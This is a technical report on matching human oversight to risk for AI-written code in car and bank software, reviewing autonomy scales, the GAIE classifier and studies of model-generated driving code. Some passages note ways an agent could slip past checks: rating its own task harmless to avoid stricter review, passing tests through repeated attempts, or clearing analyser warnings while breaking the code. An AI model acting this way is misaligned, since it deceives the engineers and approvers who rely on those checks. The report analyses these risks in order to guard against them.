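SPICE4AI is a working group at iNTACS, the body that certifies Automotive SPICE assessors. It places arrangements like these on a scale of five autonomy levels, which Elzant (2026) presented in *Introduction to SPICE4AI WG* at an online event on 19 May. The last column below is this report's own comparison of these levels with the three levels of human control.

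| Autonomy level | What the AI does | Who has authority | What becomes riskier | Level of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Assistive AI | Suggests code, tests or reviews | Engineers | More output, and too much reliance on it | 2 or 3 |
| 2: Directed agents | Carries out a task in several steps | Engineers set the goal and judge the result; the AI chooses the steps | Nobody sees how the result came about, and authorship blurs | 2, or 1 if the review comes later |
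| 3: Automated workflows | Controls the sequence of work and triggers reviews and baselines (frozen versions) | Engineers supervise at checkpoints | Steps become implicit, and people reconstruct traceability afterwards | 1, or 2 if a checkpoint controls the merge |
| 4: Autonomous engineering | Designs, implements, verifies and makes trade-offs | Mainly the AI | Human approval becomes ceremonial | None |
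| 5: Autonomous teams | Several agents fill the engineering roles and review each other | No single accountable person | Reviews are no longer independent | None |

Like Stepien's automation scale, this one runs opposite to the three levels of human control. Autonomy level 4 can also look like Level 2 from the outside. Suppose an agent changes the persistence check, its interface and its tests, and chooses a shorter wait to make the brake react sooner. An engineer who has not followed the reasoning approves the merge. The approval record would be complete, but the AI would have made a safety trade-off that belongs at Level 3. Counting approvals would not reveal this, so an assessor has to ask the engineer to explain the choice.

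The scale has no official force. Elzant presented it as working-group material, and iNTACS was still working on assessment guidelines, white papers and a library of use cases, all planned for 2026. iNTACS says it does not intend to create a new assessment model or extend Automotive SPICE. An assessor therefore cannot lower a rating just because a team works at autonomy level 4. She has to find a weakness under the existing rules, such as an author checking his own work or tests that do not match the design.

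Elzant also doubts that sampling works as well as before, because with AI "every run is effectively a new version". This goes too far for code already in the repository, which stays the same until somebody changes it. The objection is stronger when an assessor uses a sample to judge the supplier's future work. Ten sound functions from one model version are weak evidence about the code the next version will write. They are better evidence about the reviewers, if the records show which faults the reviewers found and corrected. Freitas and Pullabhotla expect assessors to interpret AI evidence differently until the guidelines stabilise, and Elzant thinks two assessors could both be right and still disagree.

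## Other schemes that match human oversight to risk

To show an assessor "clear criteria" for human control, a supplier has to decide which level applies to each task. Stepien gives no rule for tasks whose type and ASIL indicate different levels. Banks have a similar problem when an AI changes the code that decides who gets a loan. On 21 June 2026, Richard Kang published a procedure for banks called Governed AI-Assisted Engineering (GAIE). Within a week, a blog post also titled *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) matched the procedure to the permission settings of Codex CLI, a coding agent. Kang has no data from production use, so GAIE, like Stepien's model, is a proposal.

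### Three tiers for bank software

Kang rates each task on four kinds of risk: regulatory impact (whether the code belongs to a function that the regulator treats as strategic, such as lending), customer proximity (how directly customers deal with the code), reversibility (how fully the bank can undo the change), and data sensitivity. The ratings determine the task's tier. The tiers are numbered in the opposite order to Stepien's levels, so GAIE Tier 1 has the most human control.

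| | GAIE Tier 1 | GAIE Tier 2 | GAIE Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Strategic functions | Functions that affect customers | Internal tools |
| Kang's fictional example | Lower a loan threshold | Add a date filter to a mobile app | Add retry logic to the build pipeline |
| Before the AI writes code | A person approves the approach | No human check | No human check |
| Before deployment | A person approves | A person approves | Automated checks must pass |
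| Monitoring afterwards | Enhanced for 72 hours | Standard | Basic |
| Main evidence | Classification and both approvals | Approval of the deployment | Results of the automated checks |

The bank also logs the agent's actions in every tier. It links the entries cryptographically, so that later changes are detectable, and keeps them in storage that nobody can overwrite. One instance of the AI writes the code and another tests it, although both can still make the same mistake.

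GAIE Tier 1 combines two of Stepien's levels, since a person decides on the approach (Level 3) and approves the result (Level 2). GAIE Tier 2 is looser than Level 2 because the approval comes before deployment, when others may already have built on the code. GAIE Tier 3 has no equivalent in Stepien's model, where somebody reviews every change even at Level 1. It also conflicts with the review of every change that Zinovyeva and colleagues describe for safety-critical car software.

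Kang checked GAIE against the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI risk and concluded that GAIE addresses all 17 applicable requirements. No regulator has confirmed this self-assessment, and he has not yet carried out a planned survey of five to eight practitioners.

### A fault in the order of the rules

A fixed list of rules assigns the tier. The classifier goes down the list and returns the result of the first rule that matches.

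| Position | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | The code belongs to a strategic function | GAIE Tier 1 |
| Next | The code is customer-facing | GAIE Tier 2 |
| Only after that | The classifier has low confidence in its assessment | GAIE Tier 1 |
| Only after that | The code is closely connected to other code | GAIE Tier 1 |

An internal task that is easy to reverse and triggers none of these rules goes to GAIE Tier 3.

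Kang claims that the classifier has three formal properties: it is total (every task gets a tier), fail-safe (doubt leads to more oversight) and monotonic (raising a risk never reduces oversight). Totality only requires a final rule that covers any remaining tasks. The second rule breaks the other two properties.

Suppose an AI has to change how a bank's internal reporting tool rounds interest. The first rule does not match because the tool is not strategic, and the second does not match because no customer uses it. The classifier cannot determine whether the lending system uses the same rounding function, so its confidence is low and the task goes to GAIE Tier 1, where a person must approve the approach before the AI writes any code.

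If the bank also shows the rounded figures in its mobile app, the second rule matches, and the classifier returns GAIE Tier 2 without reaching the confidence check. The AI may then write the code without anyone approving the approach. The task gets less oversight than before, even though a mistake would affect more people and the uncertainty about the lending system remains. The same thing happens if the classifier identifies the function, with full confidence, as closely connected to the lending system.

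The remedy is to put every rule that returns GAIE Tier 1 ahead of the rule for customer-facing code:

1. If confidence is low or information is missing, return GAIE Tier 1.
2. If the code belongs to a strategic function, return GAIE Tier 1.
3. If the code is closely connected to other code, return GAIE Tier 1.
4. If the code is customer-facing, return GAIE Tier 2.
5. Apply the rules for the remaining tasks, again with the strictest first.

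The first match is then always the strictest. Raising the risk can make more rules match but cannot make a stricter one stop matching, so the classifier is monotonic. Kang lists machine-checked proofs of the properties as future work. Attempting such a proof, or running a short program that tried every combination of inputs, would have exposed the fault.

*AIRA* (2026), a method for auditing AI-generated code, supports addressing doubt first. A reviewer who cannot determine whether the code meets a requirement marks it "unknown". For the most important checks, "unknown" counts as a provisional failure until someone has tested the running code.

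The new order will send more tasks to GAIE Tier 1, some of them needlessly. Kang wants researchers to measure how often that happens. The order also doesn't address information that is wrong but looks certain, a problem Kang acknowledges. If the bank's list of strategic functions omits the lending system, the classifier will confidently assign too light a tier.

### The claim about speed

Kang estimates that a bank using GAIE would keep 84% to 97% of the speed of coding agents that work without such controls. He calculated this range from assumed workloads and speeds, not measurements. For each scenario, he multiplies each tier's share of the work by the fraction of speed it keeps, then adds the results.

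| Scenario | Share of work in GAIE Tiers 3 / 2 / 1 | Speed kept in each | Kang's result | Result from total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 60 / 25 / 15% | 95 / 80 / 45% | 83.8% | 78.3% |
| Moderate | 70 / 20 / 10% | 98 / 85 / 55% | 91.1% | 88.4% |
| Optimistic | 80 / 15 / 5% | 100 / 90 / 65% | 96.8% | 95.8% |

The last column corrects for slow tasks taking up more of the working day. Suppose 100 equal tasks take 100 hours without oversight. At the moderate speeds, the 70 tasks with the lightest oversight take 71.4 hours, the next 20 take 23.5 and the last 10 take 18.2. The total is 113.1 hours, so the team works at 88.4% of its original speed. Kang's method is correct only if the shares are of working time rather than number of tasks.

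The speed estimate depends more on the assumed mix of work than on the method. A team that writes brake software has few harmless internal tasks. If 60% of its work needed the strictest control, 30% the middle tier and 10% the lightest, it would keep about 65% of its speed at Kang's moderate values. The model also leaves out the time engineers spend repairing mistakes missed under lighter oversight.

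### Earning and losing autonomy

Kang recommends introducing GAIE in six phases. The bank first records evidence, then runs the classifier without acting on its results and compares them with human judgement. Next, it puts the tiers into force from the lightest to the strictest, which is safe only if agents stay away from strategic code until the strictest tier is in force. The bank moves tasks between tiers only once they are all in force, based on the evidence it has collected. Kang leaves a long-term study of such moves to future work.

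Other proposals make autonomy harder to gain than to lose. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. Raising a level requires evidence of competence in that skill and a person's recorded permission, while a drop in quality lowers it automatically. An agent that refactors code well would therefore not gain more autonomy to convert seconds into frames.

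*Soei* (2026) sets out the evidence for five levels of autonomy, from an agent that only suggests code to one that merges and deploys it. Here too, an agent can lose its level, for example when a model upgrade makes its results worse. At the middle level, people review only the claims the system has marked as unverified or contested. That would be risky for the emergency brake's code if the AI had also written the tests.

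An agent's good record is weaker evidence of its reliability than it looks. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that lets an agent update software dependencies by itself and takes a quarter without incidents as confirmation that this was the right decision. If the agent had made 100 such changes without a fault, its true fault rate could still be almost 3% at 95% confidence, and that assumes the team would have noticed every fault. This may be acceptable for routine updates, but not for code that commands the brakes. A good record also does not lower the code's ASIL, because a crash would be just as severe.

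Human oversight needs evidence too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has a tier in which a person approves every material action. A company reaches this tier only when the approval log shows that people really examined the work. A setting that requires their approval is not enough, so a GitLab project with perfect approval rules could still fail.

Some schemes grade only the AI. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes six levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. At Level 2, an AI turns a description of a function into code, and at Level 3 it turns a technical goal into a plan of changes and carries it out. An agent is at the same level whether it works on a seat heater or a brake, so a team cannot use this scale to decide how much human control a task needs.

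### A rule for car software

Kang considers his four risks the same in every industry and would change only the list of regulated functions. But in a car, customer proximity is a misleading guide to risk, because the driver uses the seat heater every day and never sees the safety-critical persistence check in the emergency brake. Kang's example for GAIE Tier 3, retry logic in the build pipeline, could also do harm in a car project, because it could repeat a failed test until it passes and so hide an intermittent fault.

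Four other inputs fit car software better:

- The ASIL of the code.
- Its distance from a safety function. A task may change what the function must do, implement it, share memory or processor time with it, or have no connection to it.
- Ease of reversal. As *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, this depends on the action and the practical cost of undoing it, not on who approved it.
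- Detectability, which means whether a check that the AI did not write would find a mistake before release.

The rule below applies the corrected order to these inputs and returns one of Stepien's three levels. The first matching condition determines the level. This illustrative rule does not come from GAIE or ISO 26262, and no team has tested it.

1. If an input is unknown, use Level 3. A person finds out what is missing and decides how to proceed.
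2. If the task changes what a safety function must do, use Level 3.
3. If the code has an ASIL or could disturb code that has one, use Level 2.
4. If the team could not easily undo the change, use Level 2.
5. If no independent check would find a mistake, use Level 2.
6. Otherwise use Level 1, with the review before the merge.

| Task | ASIL | Distance | Reversal | Detectability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
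| Reformat the hill-hold code | QM | No connection, in its own protected memory | Easy | High, since the compiled program must stay identical | 1 (rule 6) |
| Convert drivers' saved seat positions to a new format in cars already sold | QM | No connection | Hard, since the update overwrites the old data | Medium, from tests on a few models | 2 (rule 4) |
| Refactor the persistence check | D | Implements the brake function | Easy before release | High, from a colleague's eight-frame test | 2 (rule 3) |
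| Shorten the wait from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds | D | Changes what the brake must do | Easy before release | Low, since tests based on the new number would pass | 3 (rule 2) |

If the hill-hold code shared unprotected memory with the brake, the first task would move to Level 2. If nobody knew whether the memory was protected, the task would move to Level 3 until an engineer found out. The two changes that Kang's order missed, a closer connection and more doubt, therefore lead to more control here. Within Level 2, the ASIL still determines how independent the approver must be and which tests she must see.

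Under the rule, even a corrected comment in ASIL A code goes to Level 2. If a team exempted changes that leave the compiled program identical, it could miss a wrong traceability tag in a comment, because comments don't affect the compiled program.

Someone other than the agent must supply the inputs. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that a check is unreliable if the agent can skip it, and an agent that rates its own task could avoid the stricter rules by rating the task harmless.

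### What safety engineers would hand over

Practitioners decide where human oversight is needed partly on other grounds. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) asked them about work under ISO/PAS 8800 for *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with IBM as industrial partner. The thesis therefore concerns building AI components, such as a network that recognises pedestrians, rather than AI-written code.

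The two students first interviewed 12 people, including safety engineers, researchers and business developers, about problems with safety standards. They used the answers to draw diagrams showing where people must stay involved and where AI could help. Six new participants, five safety engineers and a standards specialist, then assessed the diagrams in interviews of about an hour. Two thirds of the first group and half of the second worked in Sweden. The students sorted the participants' statements into themes. When they coded a sample of the transcripts separately, their agreement was about 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

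The final diagrams cover five of the nine clauses that contain requirements. Human-on-the-loop means that a person monitors the work and intervenes if necessary.

| Clause and work | Human role | How much AI could help | How far AI could automate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: safety plan | In the loop | High | Medium |
| 8: argument that the system is safe | In the loop | High | Medium |
| 9: turning safety goals into measurable requirements | In the loop | Medium | Low |
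| 11: collecting, labelling and checking data | In the loop, partly on the loop | High | High |
| 12: verification and validation | In the loop | Medium | High for verification, medium for validation |

All participants in the second round rejected development without human involvement, mainly because an AI cannot bear legal responsibility when something goes wrong. Most would still want a person involved even if the AI worked as well as their best colleague. This argument differs from Kang's, which is based on risk. Risk varies by task and can justify leaving some tasks to automated checks, but someone has to be responsible for every task. A better model would reduce the risk but would not change who is responsible.

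The participants also distrusted output that reads well. One safety engineer said of AI-written hazard analyses that "every sentence is totally fine but it might be bogus".

The high rating for automating data work is questionable. Participants named incorrect labelling as a risk, and an AI that labels both the training images and the test images may make the same mistake in both. A network that has learned to overlook people in wheelchairs could then pass its tests.

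These ratings are opinions, and nobody has tried the diagrams in a real project. Most participants knew the specification only in general terms, and those in the second round judged the diagrams in front of the people who had drawn them. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld also left out clause 15, on confidence in the tools used to develop AI models, which comes closest to the question of how far to trust a coding assistant.

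The participants would automate verification further than validation because verification compares a result with criteria someone has already set. This distinction also applies to AI-written code. A test can show whether the persistence check waits for nine frames, but deciding whether 0.3 seconds is the right wait is validation and needs a person's judgement about real traffic.

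## Tests of model-written code for driving functions

The kind of mistake language models make determines whether an independent check would find it. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on four driving tasks by running their code in a traffic simulator. The aim was to discard useless programs before an engineer read them.

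### Six models and four driving tasks

The tasks become steadily harder:

- Speed limit: brake if the car exceeds 10 metres per second.
- Lane change: move to the right if another vehicle is in the same lane.
- Adaptive cruise control: adjust the speed to the vehicle in front.
- Evasive manoeuvre: change lanes, preferably to the left, to avoid an imminent collision.

The researchers included the evasive manoeuvre because little code for it is public, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised a solution. Each model received a description of the function and the simulator's interface, but no code skeleton or test cases. It had to write the controller in Python, which carmakers don't use for the final software, so nobody could copy the result into a product.

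For the two harder tasks, another car cuts in and brakes at 40, 80 or 120 km/h. The gap is 0.4 seconds, or about 13 metres at the highest speed, while a skilled driver needs 0.75 seconds to react. In two more scenarios, used only for the evasive manoeuvre, a third vehicle blocks the left lane. The last two scenarios require no reaction and expose programs that brake or swerve without reason.

The team ran each combination of model and task 20 times, which gave 480 programs. A program succeeded only if it passed every test for its task, fitted into the software without manual changes and controlled only the specified signal.

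| Model | Speed limit | Lane change | Cruise control | Evasive manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20 of 20 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-r1 (32B) | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder (33B) | 4 to 17 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral (7B) | 4 to 17 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 0 |
| CodeGemma (7B) | 4 to 17 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranges are there because the paper does not give every count. GPT-4 here means a version from April 2024, so these scores are historical. The samples are also small, so even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

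DeepSeek-r1 wrote 17 good programs for the speed limit task and none for the other tasks, so giving it more autonomy after the first task would have been a mistake. Model size did not help much, since the two smallest models did better on cruise control than three models more than four times as large.

GPT-4 wrote 40 programs for the harder tasks. Seven passed every test, three would not run, and the other 30 ran but failed a driving test. A team that checked only whether the code ran would have sent those 30 to a reviewer.

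### The catalogue of failures

Nouri and colleagues catalogued the typical failures for reviewers. Some programs performed a different action from the one requested. When the task was to brake, Mistral twice wrote code that reversed the speed, and both DeepSeek models wrote programs that reduced the speed without applying the brakes. The car may slow down either way, but a program that sets the speed directly bypasses the signal that the rest of the system relies on.

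Other programs performed the right action too often. If the code requests a lane change in two consecutive steps, the car moves two lanes and may leave the road. This error is easy to miss in review because the line that requests the change is itself correct.

Several models incorrectly wrote `ego_car.position[0]` for the car's position along the road, although the prompt gave the correct name, `ego_car.s`. DeepSeek-r1 added unnecessary code and in six cases wrote a test case into the controller itself, which clashed with the simulator. CodeGemma often treated the first car in a list as the vehicle ahead without checking its position, which works if the list happens to start with the right car.

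Most models also failed to handle an edge case in the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. When both cars travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the Python program stops with an error. A C program would usually continue with an infinite value, which is harmless here because the cars will never meet. But if a faulty sensor also reports a gap of zero, the result is "not a number" (NaN), so every comparison with a braking threshold is false and the brake stays off.

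The last important entry is a badly chosen threshold. Some of GPT-4's programs changed lanes too late because the safe distance or time to collision was wrong. The researchers had deliberately left these values out of the requirements, so the values in the programs were guesses. The researchers note that such values need tuning or have to come from standards, regulations or a company's experts. Changing one number might fix the program, but choosing it is a Level 3 decision.

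### Repairing code until it passes

A model can also receive the test results and try again. In their companion study on simulation-guided generation, Nouri and colleagues gave GPT-4 one chance to correct each of 20 programs for the evasive manoeuvre. A script turned the simulator's logs into sentences, for example that the car had hit the overtaking vehicle after 13.3 seconds. Three corrected programs no longer ran and three more crashed in some scenarios. Of the other 14, five passed more tests than before. For cruise control, correction fixed five of the 14 programs that had failed. The first-attempt counts match those in the other paper, so the two studies probably describe the same programs and do not confirm each other.

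Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, allowed many more attempts. They had Qwen2.5-Coder, a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, write an adaptive cruise control in C++. The code had to pass four checks, after which they called its state "verified". It then had to pass a simulation with a randomly behaving car in front to reach the "safe" state. In three independent runs, the model needed 16.3 attempts on average to become "verified":

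| Check | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| The main function has the right name and place | 2 |
| The code compiles | 2 |
| The analyser cppcheck finds no faults, including MISRA violations | 4.3 |
| The unit tests pass | 8 |

All three programs then met the requirements. They kept a distance of roughly 8 to 12 metres, against a nominal 10 metres, and stayed below the limit of 5 m/s² for acceleration and braking. But at 100 km/h, 10 metres is a gap of 0.36 seconds, less than a fifth of the two-second gap in Stepien's cruise control. Kirchner and Knoll also require a minimum distance that grows with speed, so the fixed target can conflict with that rule on a motorway. "Safe" here means that the code passed these simulations, and a company that adopts the scheme should choose a less reassuring name.

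Repeated attempts also weaken the tests as evidence. Suppose every program a model writes is faulty, but each has a 5% chance of passing the tests. After 16 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 56%. Kirchner and Knoll reduce a related risk by not telling the model which unit test failed, so that it cannot tailor the code to that test. The correction prompt in the companion study, however, describes every scenario and its result. A corrected program that passes these scenarios therefore needs to be tested on new ones before a reviewer can rely on its score.

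### Invented signals and broken coding rules

Car software depends on long lists of signals with similar names, which a general-purpose model may not have learned. Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested ten models on writing Python code that switches off the windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. The code had to use the signal names of COVESA, an industry alliance. The researchers tried three prompts and sent error messages back to the model for up to four repair attempts.

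Given only a one-line description, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex all invented signals, and none solved the task. Given a list of 20 real signals, they stopped inventing names but picked `Wiping.System.Mode` instead of the correct signal, which ends in `Wiping.Mode`. When the prompt also included a code skeleton, GPT-4o succeeded after two repairs and GPT-4.1 after one. Codex never succeeded, and the seven smaller models produced nothing sensible under any prompt.

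The scoring doesn't reflect how serious some of these failures are. A program starts at 1.0 and loses 0.2 for errors in compiling or running and 0.1 for misusing a signal. Codex's last program scored 0.9 even though it left the wipers running with the bonnet open, which was the one thing it had to prevent. Stepien's confidence score has the same weakness.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, tested instead whether generated code complies with MISRA C++, the C++ counterpart of MISRA C. He asked five chatbots for fully compliant code that calculates checksums, which are used to detect damaged data. He then used the analyser PC-lint Plus to check one program from each chatbot against the standard's 2008 edition.

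| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Result of the build |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | Failed, two errors |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | Successful |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 | Successful, two warnings |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 | Successful |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Successful, three warnings |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations did not even compile. The most common violation, accounting for 44 of 155, was an implicit conversion from signed to unsigned numbers. In a car, such a conversion can turn a speed of −1 into a very large positive value. But 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data, so the totals are a poor measure of how dangerous the code is. They also don't show whether the checksums are right. The paper lists different versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in its method and conclusion, so it is hard to tell which versions produced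 the figures.

Umer also asked the chatbots to find and fix all violations of three common rules in their own code, and together they fixed 42 of 79. Meta AI fixed only four of its 21 sign conversions, so the analyser needs to be run again even when a chatbot reports that it has corrected the code.

C code can compile and pass its unit tests yet still violate MISRA C, as Gou, Yao and colleagues note in *CertiCoder*. Code can also behave incorrectly without violating any rule, as the eight-frame counter does. Zinovyeva and colleagues even found more pattern violations in AUMOVIO's human-written C code than in generated code.

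Formal verification gives stronger evidence about behaviour. *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* (Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports success in 540 of 800 attempts for one automotive module, but only 59 and 46 of 800 for two others. Some programs broke rules that allow a signal to be read or written only once. The limit on reading matters because a signal can change between two readings. A brake function that reads the speed twice may compare one value with the threshold and calculate with another, and a unit test that holds the speed constant will not reveal the error.

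### What newer models change

The pass rates above cannot predict how a current model would perform. Newer models may well make fewer syntax errors, and the ranking of the six models is out of date. The explanations for the failures remain more relevant to current models than the pass rates or the ranking.

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) includes preliminary experiments with GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models received a written specification, the interface, the type definitions and the header files, which declare the available functions and data. When the researchers left out the formal description of the interface, the models still used the interface correctly in several cases, because the header files supplied enough context. Pavel and colleagues similarly found that models invent fewer names when the prompt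 contains the real ones. The formal description was still needed to prove that the code used the interface correctly.

Better prompts also improve compliance with coding rules. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* reports that reduction from a comparison of four models on 26 C++ tasks, with 20 runs per condition. It uses the 2023 edition of the rules, so its results are not directly comparable with Umer's, but they suggest that his single prompt was a weak test of what models can do.

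A better model does not remove the limits of static analysis. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), which covers security rather than cars, analysers flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs in one benchmark. When a warning conflicted with the task, models tended to clear the warning but break the program. An engineer who sends MISRA warnings back to a model therefore has to rerun the functional tests after every repair, even if the change looks cosmetic.

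The guessed threshold is the finding least likely to disappear as models improve. A more capable model may guess better or ask for the missing value, but it cannot work out a carmaker's chosen safety margin from a description that omits it. All the experts interviewed for the companion study agreed that models can misunderstand the industry's specialised terms, and one added that a model lacks the bigger picture of how the function will be used.

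### Which check catches which failure

The table sorts the failures by the check best placed to find them. The sorting is this report's own.

| Check | What it catches | Example | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Faulty syntax, undeclared names | An invented signal | A real signal with the wrong meaning |
| Static analyser | Risky constructs, broken coding rules | A conversion from signed to unsigned | Clean code that does the wrong thing |
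| Requirement-based test | Behaviour that contradicts a requirement | Wipers running with the bonnet open | Anything the requirement omits |
| Simulation | Dangerous interaction with the road and traffic | A double lane change | Situations that no scenario contains |
| A person who knows the vehicle | Wrong or missing requirements | A 10-metre gap on the motorway | Whatever that person overlooks |

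The boundaries depend on the programming language. A C compiler reports an undeclared name before the program runs, while Python normally reports it only when the program reaches that line. But if the C code looks up signals by text string, the compiler won't report an invented name.

Simulation does not replace requirement-based tests. In a scenario with a real obstacle, braking code with the eight-frame error still avoids the collision, so the simulator records a pass.

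### Checks before a Level 2 approval

The cheap checks should come first, so that the approver reads only code that has survived them. A reasonable sequence for ASIL-rated code is:

1. Compile the code, treat warnings as errors and check that it writes only to the signals named in the task.
2. Run the static analyser with the project's MISRA rules.
3. Run tests that someone derived from the requirements without using the model, including values on both sides of every threshold.
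4. Simulate the function, and keep some scenarios back until the model has finished its repairs.
5. Give the approver the results, the number of attempts and a list of every numerical value in the code that does not come from a requirement.

If the model changes the code, the sequence starts again. Repeating it takes little machine time. In the companion study, generating a program, correcting it and simulating both versions took less than three minutes. The record should include the number of attempts, because otherwise a program that passed on the first try looks the same in a test report as one that passed on the sixteenth. Nouri and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers some programs that have already failed, to see whether the reviewers reject them.

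A program that passes all these checks is ready for Level 2 approval, but the task does not become a Level 1 task. Passing the checks, like an agent's good record, does not lower the code's ASIL. Code for an evasive manoeuvre that passes seven scenarios can still steer the car into a cyclist if none of those scenarios includes a cyclist. The approver's job is to look for what is missing from the scenarios and requirements, which a pass rate cannot show.

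Level 1 can be enough for the wiper task. If the wipers start while a mechanic is working under the bonnet, they may bruise a hand. Plausible ratings of S1, E2 and C2 add up to 5, which puts the function at QM. An ordinary review before the merge is sufficient if the function cannot disturb safety-related code, engineers can easily undo the change, and a colleague has written a test that opens the bonnet while the wipers are running. The same five checks would leave the evasive manoeuvre at Level 2, even if every program the model wrote had passed its tests.

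## AUMOVIO's coding assistant in production projects

In the tests so far, models wrote small functions for a simulator or an analyser, and the code did not have to go into a car. In October 2026, Zinovyeva and colleagues published a study of an assistant that engineers used on active C and C++ projects at AUMOVIO, formerly Continental's automotive technology business. Unlike NVIDIA's requirements reviewer, this assistant writes code as well as checking it.

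The study was not an outside evaluation, because AUMOVIO built the assistant with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the assistant's models, and AWS lists six of the study's eight authors as its staff.

### Three tools and one long prompt

The assistant runs in Cline, an open-source extension for code editors. Cline can call three tools: `generate` writes a function, `edit` changes existing code, and `verify` looks for violations of coding and architecture rules. The language model may call any of them by itself, and a developer can also run `verify` directly on any code, including a colleague's old code.

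Direct access to `verify` lets people run the check without the agent, which helps with approval before merging. Developers often correct the AI's code by hand, and the agent's earlier check does not cover those corrections. An approver with access can run `verify` on the exact version she is about to approve.

A script built the prompts for the training and test data, starting with the function's signature and the comment above it. The comment cites requirements only by number, and a model can't work out a requirement from its number, so the script looked up each one in an export from DOORS, IBM's requirements database, and inserted the full text. It also added the diagram of the intended behaviour, which a language model can read because it is written in PlantUML, a notation that describes drawings in words. Finally, it added the signatures of functions that already existed. In early trials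 with a general-purpose model, the code was often good but duplicated AUMOVIO's own libraries, according to AWS's *AUMOVIO Boosts Software Development with an Agentic Coding Assistant*.

Seeing the requirement and the diagram side by side would also help a human reviewer spot conflicts between them. The study's example is the ASIL D function mentioned earlier, which checks engine speed and temperature. One requirement specifies protective measures when the coolant exceeds 110 °C. But in the diagram, the temperature check happens only if the engine speed is valid, and the code follows the diagram. At 6,100 revolutions per minute and 120 °C, the function reports the speed and returns without checking the temperature. Unless another component monitors the coolant, the engine overheats without protection.

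### Fewer violations than the engineers' own code

Zinovyeva and colleagues collected about 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code and tested the models on 822 held-back functions, 574 in C and 248 in C++. Some were general-purpose models given only a carefully written prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned one of these, Qwen3 32B, by training it further on AUMOVIO's code. Automatic checkers then counted rule violations in the models' functions and in the engineers' originals. The table gives the average number of violations per function, so lower is better.

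| Who wrote the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture | Seconds to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, prompt only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 | 110 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 | 94 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned on curated data | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt only | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 | 29 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompt only | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 | 15 |
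| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 | – |

In C, every model had fewer violations than the engineers, and the best model had half as many coding violations as they did. In C++, the engineers had the fewest coding violations. The researchers suggest that the C rules mostly concern a single function, such as checking a pointer before using it, and fit easily into a prompt. The C++ rules depend more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, which a model is unlikely to know unless it was trained on the company's code.

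A "violation" here means less than it would in a MISRA report. The checkers are custom-made and, according to AWS, use regular expressions, which search the source text for patterns. The researchers say they do not treat the counts as a measure of MISRA or AUTOSAR compliance. They also did not compile the code, run unit tests or check whether the functions met their requirements. Code with zero violations could therefore still be wrong, for example by reporting every engine as healthy.

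### How a null check improves the score

A null check tests whether a pointer refers to anything before the program uses it. Suppose two versions of a function return the distance to the obstacle ahead:

```c
/* Version 1 */
float gap(const Target *t)
{
    return t->distance;
}

/* Version 2 */
float gap(const Target *t)
{
    float result = 0.0F;
    if (t != NULL)
    {
        result = t->distance;
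    }
    return result;
}
```

An engineer may write version 1 because the only function that calls `gap` has already tested the pointer. A checker that searches `gap` for a null check still counts a violation. Zinovyeva and colleagues found that AUMOVIO's engineers often left out local checks because another part of the program already ensured the condition, whereas the models added them everywhere.

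Version 2 gets the better score. But if the caller has already tested the pointer, testing it again doesn't make the car safer. The second test takes up memory, complicates the calculation of the function's longest running time, and requires a unit test with a null pointer to cover a branch that the real program never takes.

The extra test can help if a colleague later adds a second caller that does not test the pointer. Version 1 may then crash or read a meaningless distance. Version 2 avoids this by returning a distance of zero, but an emergency brake could treat that as an obstacle touching the bumper. With a default of 999 metres, the brake would stay off. The pattern checker would score both defaults the same, although choosing between them is a safety decision that belongs at Level 3.

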